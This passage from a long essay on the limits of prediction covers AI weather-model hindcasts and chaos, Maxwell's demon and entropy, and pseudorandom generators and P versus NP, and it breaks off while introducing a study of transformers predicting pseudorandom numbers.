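*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather currently pass a common test of accuracy for about 9.3 days. A forecast passes while the correlation between its departures from normal conditions and the real ones stays above 0.6. If errors doubled every three days, starting with errors a tenth the size would add 10 days. The estimate of 15 days implies a gain of only about 6. Lorenz's sum leads us to expect this kind of diminishing return, although the 9.3-day and 15-day figures come from different models.

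On these estimates, a superintelligence with excellent instruments might roughly double the range of day-by-day forecasts. That would be very valuable, but the superintelligence still could not predict storms a month ahead.

### Hindcasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim challenged these estimates with GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on reconstructions of past weather. They took their starting states from ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and asked whether slightly different starting states would have produced better forecasts.

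The researchers ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They calculated how a small change in each starting value would affect the total error, adjusted all the values to reduce it, and ran the model again. They began with a two-day forecast period, repeated the adjustment up to 100 times, and then lengthened the period by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At day 10 the adjusted starts cut the average squared error by 86%, and by 77% in the least successful case. For 61 of the starting times they extended the fitting to 32 days. These *hindcasts*, or forecasts of weather that has already happened, still showed detectable skill at 33 days and passed the 0.6 test until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so ordinary measurements could not have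 ruled out these starting states.

This shows that there are starting states from which GraphCast follows the real weather for a month. It doesn't let anyone forecast a month ahead, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather of that month to find those states. A forecaster might have a million starting states that all fit this morning's measurements. One of the million runs may match the weather a month from now, but the forecaster can't tell which one until the month has passed. Lorenz (1975) made the general point that if we can't tell from observations which starting state is the true one, we have no basis for saying which of the later states will follow. Vonich and Hakim agree that finding such states in real time is an open problem.

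It is also unclear whether the adjusted states were closer to the truth. An adjustment can improve a forecast by correcting a bad measurement or by compensating for a fault in GraphCast. If the adjustments mostly corrected measurements, they should help other models too. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, at day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

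A follow-up makes the second explanation look more important. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the known outcome. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% of the model's size, also cut the day-10 error by 86%. If adjusting the model works as well as adjusting the starting state, the success of the latter is poor evidence that the original starting state was wrong.

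They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Over ten days, the benefit to GraphCast from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. So a large part of the original improvement was probably specific to GraphCast. Some of the remaining improvement may come from faults that the two models share, which this check can't detect.

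In a final experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error further. Fitting more corrections to a known outcome usually reduces the error, whether or not the corrections describe anything real. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day hindcasts are evidence of a longer limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

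### AI models without the butterfly

AI weather models are also weak evidence about the limit because most of them lack the fast growth of small errors on which Lorenz's 1969 argument depends. In a 2023 test that Palmer describes, Selz and Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. These differences grew very rapidly at first in physics-based models, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

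Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer AI models, each of which generates many possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid initial growth poorly. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physics equations with machine learning, failed most clearly. At scales of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ones, and the gap did not close quickly. The other three models began with about as much small-scale spread as the physics-based forecasts, which left little growth to test at that scale. The test was also limited to forecasts that began on one day in June 2021.

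In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones removed small amounts of noise that the researchers had added to the models' inputs.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect in neural-network weather models to coarse-graining. The training data record the atmosphere on a coarse grid, often at intervals of 6 to 24 hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions. A network can still learn how those motions affect the large systems on average, but because it doesn't simulate them, it doesn't reproduce their fast-growing errors.

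They tested this on a simplified model of the atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

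Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues could look for the same trade-off in a real forecasting system. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gave the 9.3 days of useful skill. The version that moves ahead one hour at a time showed growth more like the butterfly effect, and its skill lasted only 2 days. (They don't claim that this was the true butterfly effect, because even hourly data leave out a great deal.)

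Another network, trained to run the weather backward, predicted the past successfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing erase small differences, so when a physics simulation is run backward, its errors grow quickly until it fails. The network could run backward only because it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

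This makes AI models unreliable for measuring how far ahead the weather is predictable. If a model's errors grow too slowly, two runs of it will stay similar for longer than two real atmospheres would. Vonich and Hakim suggest a different reading, in which small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly and the AI models lose little by omitting them. In support of this, their hindcasts followed the real atmosphere, not another run of GraphCast. Durran and Gingrich (2014) partly support this reading too. They studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large-scale starting state may often limit forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. But their conclusion applies to current forecasts, which still have sizable large-scale errors, and doesn't show what would happen once those errors were removed. The most convincing evidence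 for a 30-day horizon would be a series of successful 30-day forecasts made before the outcome was known.

### Fifty forecasts instead of one

Forecasters can't tell from a single forecast whether it is about to fail, so weather services run an *ensemble*, typically of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 35 of the 50 show rain in a city on Friday, the forecaster can announce a 70% chance of rain, after correcting for any known bias. The apprentice who had the true rule for the fish pond got her probabilities the same way.

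The spread of the ensemble also shows how predictable the atmosphere is on a particular day. The two-week horizon is an average, and Palmer notes that it is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Relief agencies already use the ensemble's probabilities. They choose a threshold in advance, and if the probability of a disaster exceeds it, they send food and medicine before the storm arrives.

Early AI models were poorly suited to forecasting a range of possible outcomes. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by forecasting the average of those outcomes. If a storm will hit one of two cities, the average is a weak storm over both, which won't happen. Newer systems such as GenCast and AIFS-ENS instead generate several sharper forecasts, each showing a different possible outcome. Many train on a score that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as rainfall,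 by adding up the squared errors in the forecast probability of exceeding each possible amount.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI systems now rival physics-based ones at forecasting from hours to about a month ahead, with well-calibrated ensembles and much less computing. FuXi-S2S, one of the best at long range, extended useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a huge pattern of cloud and rain that moves slowly around the tropics, from about 30 days to 36. In 2013, ECMWF's monthly ensemble could predict it about 27 days ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model, trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather, that was about as skilful as ECMWF's system at forecasting weeks to months ahead.

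These gains are steady but don't extend to every AI model. In a test called ChaosBench, models built for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse after about 10 days than *climatology*, which gives the usual conditions for the time of year. Beucler and colleagues add that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, because their training data contain nothing similar.

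A forecast can extend to day 36 without breaking the two-week limit because it predicts something less detailed, such as the chance that the third week from now will be among the wettest fifth for the season. Averaging over a week or a region removes much of the detail that chaos makes unpredictable, and what remains depends partly on slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures and soil moisture. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) therefore criticizes training long-range models to reproduce the whole atmosphere, since much of their capacity goes into details that nobody can predict.

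### Why climate outlasts weather

Eventually even the ensemble loses all trace of its starting state, and its 50 forecasts differ as much as 50 randomly chosen years. The best prediction is then climatology, which doesn't get worse with time. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on July 10 three years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the sun will be higher and the days longer. Chaos moves the atmosphere from one possible state to another. Sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air largely determine how often each kind of state occurs, and they don't depend on this morning's eddies. (This assumes that the climate doesn't have several separate patterns of long-run behavior, a possibility that Heninger and Johnson raised for brains.)

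Climate scientists use the same reasoning when they estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide. They change the conditions and calculate how the averages and extremes respond, rather than trying to forecast a particular day in 2080.

Forecasting the climate requires a good law more than a precise starting state, and past weather alone may not supply that law. Beucler and colleagues describe a comparison in which AI models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the actual sea surface temperatures. Several reproduced its main features, but some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers made the sea uniformly warmer than anything in the training data, the models gave different results. Physics-based models also give different estimates of how much the planet will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide. A better understanding of clouds might resolve those differences,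 but better measurements of today's wind would do almost nothing to help. A superintelligence could therefore improve forecasts of the climate of 2080, even though it could never forecast the weather on a given day that year.

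## Why a box of gas is described by temperature and pressure

A sealed box of gas is an extreme case of the difference between weather and climate. Nobody can predict which molecules will be colliding a millionth of a second from now, but if the box is well insulated, its temperature and pressure will be the same next year. People use these two numbers partly because they can't follow the molecules, which raises the question of whether temperature is a fact about the gas or about the people measuring it.

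In a simple gas such as argon, the atoms' average energy of motion is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Someone who knew the speed of every atom could calculate the temperature from this average, and the result would match a thermometer reading. One atom may easily have half or twice the average energy, but the average over a mole of atoms (about 6 × 10²³ of them) typically differs from its expected value by about one part in a trillion, so a statistical description can be very precise.

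Entropy depends more on the observer, because it is the information still missing about the exact state. A mole of argon at room temperature weighs 40 grams, fills about 24 liters at ordinary pressure, and has an entropy of about 155 J/K. One bit equals k ln 2 in these units, so someone who knows only the temperature and pressure is missing

155 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 0.693) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits

or about 27 bits per atom. Writing them all down would fill a trillion two-terabyte drives.

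### A gram of matter at Sirius

Even a predictor that had all of those bits would need to know about everything that acts on the gas from outside. In 1913 the French mathematician Émile Borel considered the effect of moving a gram of matter in a distant star by one centimeter. The movement slightly changes the pull of gravity on a box of gas on Earth, and collisions between molecules amplify the change.

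Most of the change has no effect, because it pushes all the molecules equally. What matters is the difference between the pulls on two molecules that are about to collide, which may be 10⁻⁷ m apart. That difference is an acceleration of about 10⁻⁸⁹ m/s². In the 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds between collisions, it shifts one molecule relative to the other by

½ × 10⁻⁸⁹ × (2 × 10⁻¹⁰)² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ m

The rest of the estimate needs some figures for air, which Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, provides. A molecule is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m across and flies about 300 times that distance between collisions. As on the pinball table, each collision magnifies an error in position, here by roughly the same factor of 300. The shift has to grow about 10⁹⁹-fold before the molecule misses one that it would otherwise have hit. That takes

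log 10⁹⁹ / log 300 ≈ 40 collisions

Givental thinks the effective factor is smaller than 300 and uses 10 to be cautious, which raises the answer to 99 collisions. A molecule collides about 5 billion times a second, so the gram at Sirius changes its path within 20 nanoseconds. This alters the path of every molecule it now hits or misses, and soon the path of every molecule in the box.

Physicists have made up more extreme versions. Givental cites one by Michael Berry that uses the gravity of electrons at the edge of the visible universe, and a few dozen collisions are still enough. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) uses the flap of a butterfly's wing in the Andromeda galaxy and arrives at about 30 collisions. That number is low partly because the paper counts the whole change in the pull on a molecule, not just the difference between neighbors. The disturbed molecules would then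 alter the weather on Earth within a couple of weeks.

In practice, a predictor would lose track of the molecules even sooner because of the uncertainty principle. The formula that gave the smallest useful error for a pinball, √(ħτ/2m), gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m for a molecule of air. That is larger than the molecule itself, so even the best possible measurement can't reliably show which other molecule it will hit next. Givental concludes that the exact path of a molecule has no physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds. More computing power would not help, because the predictor would no longer have the information it needs to calculate the path.

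### The demon's memory

In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested what someone could gain by knowing where the molecules are. He imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that watches individual molecules. In one version, a partition with a small door divides a box of gas. The demon opens the door whenever a molecule approaches from the left and shuts it whenever one approaches from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the right, where it can drive a piston. The demon seems to have broken the *second law of thermodynamics*, according to which the total entropy of an isolated system tends to increase and doesn't fall.

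In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. In Szilard's engine, which Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* describes, the demon slides a divider into the middle of a box and finds out which half the molecule is in. This is one bit of information. The demon then ties the divider to a weight by a string and pulley, arranged so that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the divider toward the empty half. The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, so while its space grows from V/2 to V the molecule does work equal to

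W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the warm walls of the box, which keep the molecule moving at its usual average speed. A demon that didn't know which half the molecule was in would rig the string the wrong way half the time and gain nothing on average. So each bit lets the demon extract at most kT ln 2 of work, and it can apparently repeat the cycle forever, using the room's heat to run a motor.

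Szilard replied that the demon has to use energy to make its measurements. The French physicist Léon Brillouin made this a general law, which *Disentangling Brillouin’s negentropy law of information* (2025) restates: acquiring information takes at least as much energy as the energy equivalent of the resulting drop in entropy.

The more common answer today, from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, is that the demon must spend energy to erase its memory. Bennett argued in 1982 that a measurement requires no minimum energy if the demon records the result in a blank memory. After the weight has risen, however, the memory still contains "left" or "right", and the demon must erase it before the next round. Erasing it turns two possible states into one. The laws of motion can run backward, so they never merge two different states of the world into one. The difference between "left" and "right" must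 therefore survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and Landauer had shown in 1961 that this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat. The demon has to supply that energy, which uses up everything it gained from the bit.

The same reasoning explains why the demon needs a record. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), considers a molecule that is now on the right side of Maxwell's box. Either it was there from the start or the demon let it through. The gas looks the same in both cases, so the demon's memory must differ. A demon with a large blank memory can work for a long time before it has to erase anything, and the remaining blank space measures how much more work it can do.

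Some physicists reject Landauer's version and prefer Brillouin's. The dispute matters little here, because under both versions the demon can't extract net work over a complete cycle.

Someone who knew all 1.6 × 10²⁵ missing bits about the mole of argon could in principle use them to obtain up to 155 × 298 ≈ 46,000 joules of work, enough to lift a 70 kg person about 67 meters. Most of this energy would come from the surroundings as heat, because the atoms' motion contains only about 3,700 joules. Erasing the record of those bits afterward would take at least 46,000 joules of work.

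### Hot water and two kinds of argon

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extends this idea in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). He argues that if you knew the state of every molecule in a glass of hot water, the water would be cold in a real thermodynamic sense, because you could draw electricity from it and leave behind an ice cube.

Szilard's engine relates information to energy at a rate of kT ln 2 of work per bit, which answers the objection that thermodynamics is about energy and energy has no counterpart in information theory. Whatever someone knew about the molecules, a thermometer in the glass would still read 90 °C and the water would still scald anyone who drank it, because the molecules' average energy is a property of the water. Their knowledge would only affect how much of that energy they could put to use.

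Jaynes, who treated statistical physics as reasoning from partial knowledge, made a similar point with an example that Quanta Magazine retells. A divider separates two kinds of argon that seem identical, but only one dissolves in whifnium, an element that nobody has discovered yet. When a scientist lifts the divider, the gases mix with no apparent change, and the scientist calculates that the entropy has stayed the same. After whifnium is discovered, another scientist calculates that the entropy has risen. For half a mole of each kind, the increase is 5.8 J/K, or one bit per atom, enough to identify which kind of argon it is. With a piston made of whifnium, the second scientist could have obtained up to 1,700 joules from the mixing.

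Neither scientist has made a mistake. Jaynes held that a gas has an entropy only relative to the variables someone uses to describe it. The philosopher Kenneth Denbigh objected in a 1985 textbook that this view "would tend to undermine the objectivity of the scientific enterprise."

Daniel C also argues that entropy should be objective, because a demon's ability to do work shouldn't change when a bystander changes their mind about what is in its memory. Daniel C therefore prefers *algorithmic entropy*, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state. If all the atoms are in one corner, a short program is enough, because it can repeat almost the same position for each of them. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it does depend slightly on the choice of computer, and someone still has to choose how coarse a description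 the program should print. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Daniel C explains the bystander's case by pointing out that a person who learns what is in the demon's memory has a physical copy of it in their own brain, and could use that copy to help clear the memory. Knowledge, on this account, is a physical relation between two objects. Anyone can check whether Jaynes's whifnium piston moves. Entropy is relative to an observer much as a train's speed is relative to the ground or to another train, and neither is a matter of opinion. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and collaborators have defined a measure that includes this dependence on the observer, which they call *observational entropy*. To calculate it, one specifies which properties an observer can measure, then assigns equal probability to every microstate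 that fits the results.

### Wolfram's bounded observers

None of this explains why entropy increases. In *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram attributes the increase to the limits of observers. If we know the exact state of a deterministic system, there is only one state it could be in at any later time, so its entropy stays at zero. Wolfram argues that many such systems are also computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict them much faster than by running them step by step. An observer with limited computing power can't trace a scrambled state back to its simple beginning, so the state looks random and the observer calls it heat. He adds that other observers, or even people with future technology, "might see things differently."

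Wolfram supports this with simulations. In one, particles move around a grid according to a fixed, reversible rule. An orderly block of them soon breaks up into a pattern that looks random, though the simulation has no random input. Simple data compression can shorten the description of the block but not of the later patterns. In another simulation, Wolfram replaced round molecules with squares that never turn, so small errors don't grow. The gas still became disordered once some of the squares were heavier and slightly out of line. This result is useful because people often assume that the second law depends on chaos.

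The standard explanation, which goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, doesn't depend on anyone's computing power. Suppose a piston holds a mole of gas in the left half of a box, and someone pulls the piston back. Each atom now has twice as much room, so the microstates available to the gas outnumber those with every atom still on the left by 2^(6 × 10²³) to 1. Nearly every microstate the gas could have started in leads to the gas filling the box. A few would keep it on the left, but these are so rare that we should never expect to see one.

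An old objection to this is that the laws of motion equally allow the gas to return to the left half. It would do so if we reversed the velocity of every molecule after the gas had spread out. Boltzmann's defenders reply that such reversed states exist but are a minute fraction of all the states in which the gas fills the box.

The standard explanation can't account for why the gas started in such a rare state. Someone pushed the piston, using energy from food, which came from sunlight. Tracing the causes further back leads to an early universe in an extraordinarily improbable state, for which physicists have no agreed explanation. Wolfram's simulations also rely on a special state. When Wolfram runs the reversible rule backward from the orderly block, disorder grows in that direction too, so later states are more disordered only because the block comes first.

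The two accounts differ most clearly on why we never see a gas unmix itself. According to Wolfram, preparing a state that would unmix takes more computation than we can manage. That may explain why engineers don't build such states, but it doesn't explain why the air in a sealed tomb, which nobody prepared, doesn't gather in one corner. The rarity of these states explains both cases.

Reversing a system doesn't always require computation. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn discovered the *spin echo*, in which a radio pulse brings magnetic nuclei back into step after they have drifted apart, without anyone calculating how far each one has drifted. Doing the same to a gas would be much harder, mainly because tiny outside disturbances would knock the molecules off their return paths, rather than because of a shortage of computing power. The movement of a gram of matter at the distance of Sirius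 would do this within 20 nanoseconds.

Wolfram is right that a better-informed observer would see something we can't. An ideal predictor that knew the exact microstate of the gas could work out which half of the box it came from. But like us, it would still see the gas fill the box, because the number of atoms on each side changes whether or not anyone is watching. For the same reason, Quanta Magazine goes too far in suggesting that time would stop flowing for a computer able to track every particle in the universe. For a real gas, measurement limits prediction before computation does. A predictor with unlimited computing power but only physically possible measurements would still lose track of the molecules in a few nanoseconds.

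### Whether a superintelligence would still use temperature

An argument by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth implies that even a superintelligence would have to describe the gas statistically. Imagine billiard balls that bounce forever without friction, and a predictor that knows their starting positions to ten decimal places. After enough collisions, where the balls go depends on digits that the predictor never measured. In a sense the original information still exists, but as relationships between the balls' rough positions and their finest digits, which are useless to someone who can see only the rough positions. Similarly, knowing that two hidden coins match doesn't help you guess whether either one is heads.

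An error in the total energy of the balls doesn't grow, because collisions conserve energy. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. Only these few quantities are useful for predicting the distant future. In a gas, they determine the temperature and pressure. Jaynes's rule assigns equal probability to every microstate that fits them, which gives ordinary statistical physics.

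If this is right, any observer even slightly uncertain about the molecules would end up with the same short list, and the uncertainty principle guarantees that every observer is. The choice of temperature would then not depend on anything peculiar to human senses. Wentworth's wider project looks for concepts that very different minds would share. A discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a report on that project, links the project to Jaynes. Jaynes had to choose which quantities counted as macroscopic, while Wentworth asks which information about a system still matters far away or much later.

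A superintelligence might try to escape by measuring the gas continuously, as the camera did with the pinball. At Givental's cautious rate, an error grows tenfold with each collision, which destroys log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of what the observer knew about an atom. Taking the figures for air as a rough guide to argon, a mole loses about

3.3 × (5 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10²³) ≈ 10³⁴ bits per second

Erasing old records at that rate would take at least 3 × 10¹³ watts, more than all the power humanity uses. Keeping them would fill the trillion drives about 600 million times every second. These figures are for only 40 grams of gas, and they ignore the uncertainty principle, which would make the attempt fail anyway. Following a few well-isolated atoms is far more practical, and a superintelligence doing that might have little use for temperature.

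The argument is less convincing for things more complicated than a gas in equilibrium. Critics point out that genes survive for millions of years because cells keep copying them, and that people lock their doors to keep their belongings where they left them. Two hard drives at the same temperature can hold different files for decades. Wentworth replies that a useful summary can describe either a whole system or a small part of it, such as its genes. That seems fair, but it makes the list of lasting quantities much longer, and Wentworth agrees that only observation can show how long the list is for a particular system.

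The list can also include quantities that change. Suppose a biologist's count of 1,000 cells is off by 1%, and the cells double every hour. After ten hours the error is about ten times the size of the original colony but still only 1% of the total, so the count remains a good summary.

Another objection is that physical chaos has little to do with many of the concepts people use. It may explain why we describe a sheet of paper by its weight, but not why we call the writing on it surreal or accurate. A document about an ancient event can be accurate even if no trace of the event survives to check it against. Wentworth accepts that chaos doesn't produce all human concepts, and hopes the broader idea of information that matters far away will explain the rest.

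A superintelligence might describe even a gas with more quantities than we do. Something like Jaynes's whifnium story has already happened with neon. In 1913 the British physicist J. J. Thomson reported evidence that neon contains two kinds of atom, which chemists had been unable to tell apart. If the two kinds start out separate, letting them mix through a suitable piston could in principle yield roughly 800 joules of work per mole of ordinary neon. Nobody had known this work was available. A superintelligence that found more such differences could record extra quantities alongside temperature and pressure.

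## Pseudorandom numbers, which are determined but look random

A predictor loses track of a gas because it can't measure the molecules precisely enough, however fast it calculates. With a *pseudorandom generator*, calculation is the only obstacle. The generator is a short deterministic program that expands a starting number, the *seed*, into a long stream of digits that look random. Computers use these programs to shuffle cards, run simulations and make encryption keys. The program involves no chance or measurement error, and anyone can read it, but the seed is secret.

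Some generators are easy to break. Here is a weak one, which calculates each number from the last:

x′ = 37x + 12 mod 101

"Mod 101" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 5, the rule gives 37 × 5 + 12 = 197, which leaves a remainder of 96. The next two numbers are 29 and 75.

Suppose a predictor has seen only 5, 96 and 29. It knows that the rule has the form ax + c mod 101, but not what a and c are. The two steps it has seen tell it that

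96 = 5a + c (mod 101)
29 = 96a + c (mod 101)

Subtracting the first line from the second eliminates c and leaves −67 = 91a. Adding 101 to −67 gives 34, so 91a must leave a remainder of 34 when divided by 101, and the only multiplier below 101 that works is 37. Then c = 96 − 5 × 37 = −89, which becomes 12 after adding 101. The predictor can now calculate every later number, starting with 75 for the fourth and 60 for the fifth.

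Programmers call this a *linear congruential generator*. Many programming languages have included one because it is fast and its output is good enough for games and simple simulations. Much larger numbers don't fix the flaw, because the same subtraction still works.

### Passing every fast test

Cryptographers want a generator that no trick of this kind can break. Finzi and colleagues give the standard definition. Let G be a program that stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string, and let u be a truly random string of the same length. Let D be a test that reads a string and answers 1 for "generated" or 0 for "random". G is a cryptographic pseudorandom generator if, for every fast test D,

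|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| is negligible

A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length k. The difference is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³, and so on.

A generator can fail this definition and still be harder to break than the first example. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a bias in RC4, a generator once used to encrypt a large share of web traffic. The second byte of its output is zero for about one seed in 128, when it should be one in 256. A predictor can use this bias to beat chance, even though it doesn't reveal the seed.

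In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that passing every fast test is equivalent to having an unpredictable next bit. One direction is easy to show. If a program can predict the next bit better than chance, we can turn it into a test by having it guess each bit of a string and counting how often it is right.

The other half is that any successful test can be turned into a predictor. Suppose a test outputs "generated" for 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit strings and for 50% of random ones. If we start with a random string and replace its bits with the generator's, one at a time from the left, the test's rate of "generated" outputs rises by 10 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must raise it by 0.01 points or more. To predict the bit at that position, we keep the generator's earlier bits, fill that position and all later ones with random bits, and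 run the test. If it outputs "generated", we guess the random bit we put at that position, and otherwise we guess the opposite bit. This guess will be right at least 50.01% of the time.

So a fast predictor facing a cryptographic generator can't do noticeably better than giving each bit a 50% chance of being 1, as it would for a fair coin.

For most purposes, such a generator is therefore as good as real randomness. Finzi and colleagues use the example of quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices. If quicksort ran measurably slower with a generator's output than with truly random bits, timing it would be a fast test that the generator fails.

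### Trying every seed

An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power can run the generator on every possible seed and discard those whose output doesn't match what it has seen. With a 256-bit seed there are 2²⁵⁶ candidates, and each bit of output eliminates about half of the wrong ones. After 300 bits, the chance that any wrong seed remains is about 1 in 18 trillion. From then on the predictor gets every bit right, for a Brier score of 0. By the ordinary definition, the entropy of a billion bits of output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines them all.

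A superintelligence would have to do this search with a physical computer. Written out, 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷. If testing a seed meant erasing only one bit, at Landauer's room-temperature minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the whole search would take

10⁷⁷ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

which is nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A real test would erase far more than one bit.

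A computer as cold as deep space would need about a hundredth as much energy for this search, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit altogether. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching N possibilities in roughly √N steps, which reduces the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that would still take 10²² years. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

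Anyone still worried can use a longer seed. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. A 1,024-bit seed would take even Grover's method about 10¹⁵⁴ steps. Making a seed that long requires about 400 rolls of a die. (The rolls have to be unpredictable too, which is why computers usually take their seeds from physical noise.)

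A superintelligence therefore couldn't find a long random seed by trying every possible seed. It would need a shortcut, like the subtraction that broke the first generator.

### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that any generator is free of shortcuts, and Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographic generators are only conjectured to exist. A proof that they exist would also settle P versus NP, an open problem in computer science.

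P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, again meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check, even though filling in a large one may take a very long time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, meaning that some NP problems can't be solved quickly.

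If P equaled NP, no cryptographic generator could exist. Suppose a predictor has seen 300 bits of output from a generator with a 256-bit seed. It first checks whether any seed starting with 0 would produce those bits. This is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed seed by running the generator. If such a seed exists, the predictor records 0, and otherwise it records 1. It then repeats the check for the second bit, keeping the first bit fixed, and after 256 checks it has the whole seed.

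Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that secure generators exist. NP problems might be hard only in rare cases, whereas a generator has to be hard to predict for nearly every seed. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that cryptographic generators exist exactly when *one-way functions* do, which are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist either.

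For now, the main reason to trust a generator such as ChaCha20, which the Linux operating system uses, is that experts have spent years trying to break it and failed. Their failure is good evidence that humans can't break it, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't, because it might find a shortcut they missed.

### A machine that could solve NP problems

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered what a fast method for NP problems would make possible. We could use it to find the smallest circuit, or roughly the shortest fast program, that outputs a given set of data, such as past stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. Aaronson wrote that studying these circuits might let us get rich on Wall Street, retrace evolution or even write Shakespeare's 38th play, because what we can compress we can understand,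 and "that which we can understand we can predict."

This works well for a list such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, continued for another hundred numbers. A circuit could store the list, but a much smaller one adds the last two numbers to get the next. Finding the smallest circuit would therefore reveal the rule without anyone having to think of it first, and the rule gives the next number.

It is less clear how well it would work for stock prices. If the prices contain a regularity, the smallest circuit will use it. But much of the circuit might just record the effects of wars, inventions and other events that earlier prices didn't determine, and that part wouldn't help predict tomorrow's price. If all traders had the same machine, their trades would also soon eliminate any pattern it found.

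A fast method for solving NP problems would remove much of the limit on computation but wouldn't change the limit on information. It could recover a generator's seed from 300 bits of output, because those bits are enough to determine the seed. It still couldn't forecast next month's storms, which today's weather measurements don't determine.

Aaronson suggests using the difficulty of NP problems as a guide to physics, somewhat like the rule that nothing travels faster than light. If a proposed theory would allow a machine that solves the hardest NP problems quickly, that is a reason to doubt the theory. His suggestion is about which machines our universe allows, including any superintelligence, while whether P equals NP is a mathematical question with the same answer in any universe. No one knows a fast way to solve the hardest NP problems, even with a quantum computer.

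### Neural networks that learn weak generators

Breaking the generator at the start of this section took some algebra. Researchers have recently studied whether a neural network can learn to break such generators from examples alone. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from many linear congruential generators. They then tested the networks on sequences from generators whose multiplier a and added constant c had not appeared in training.

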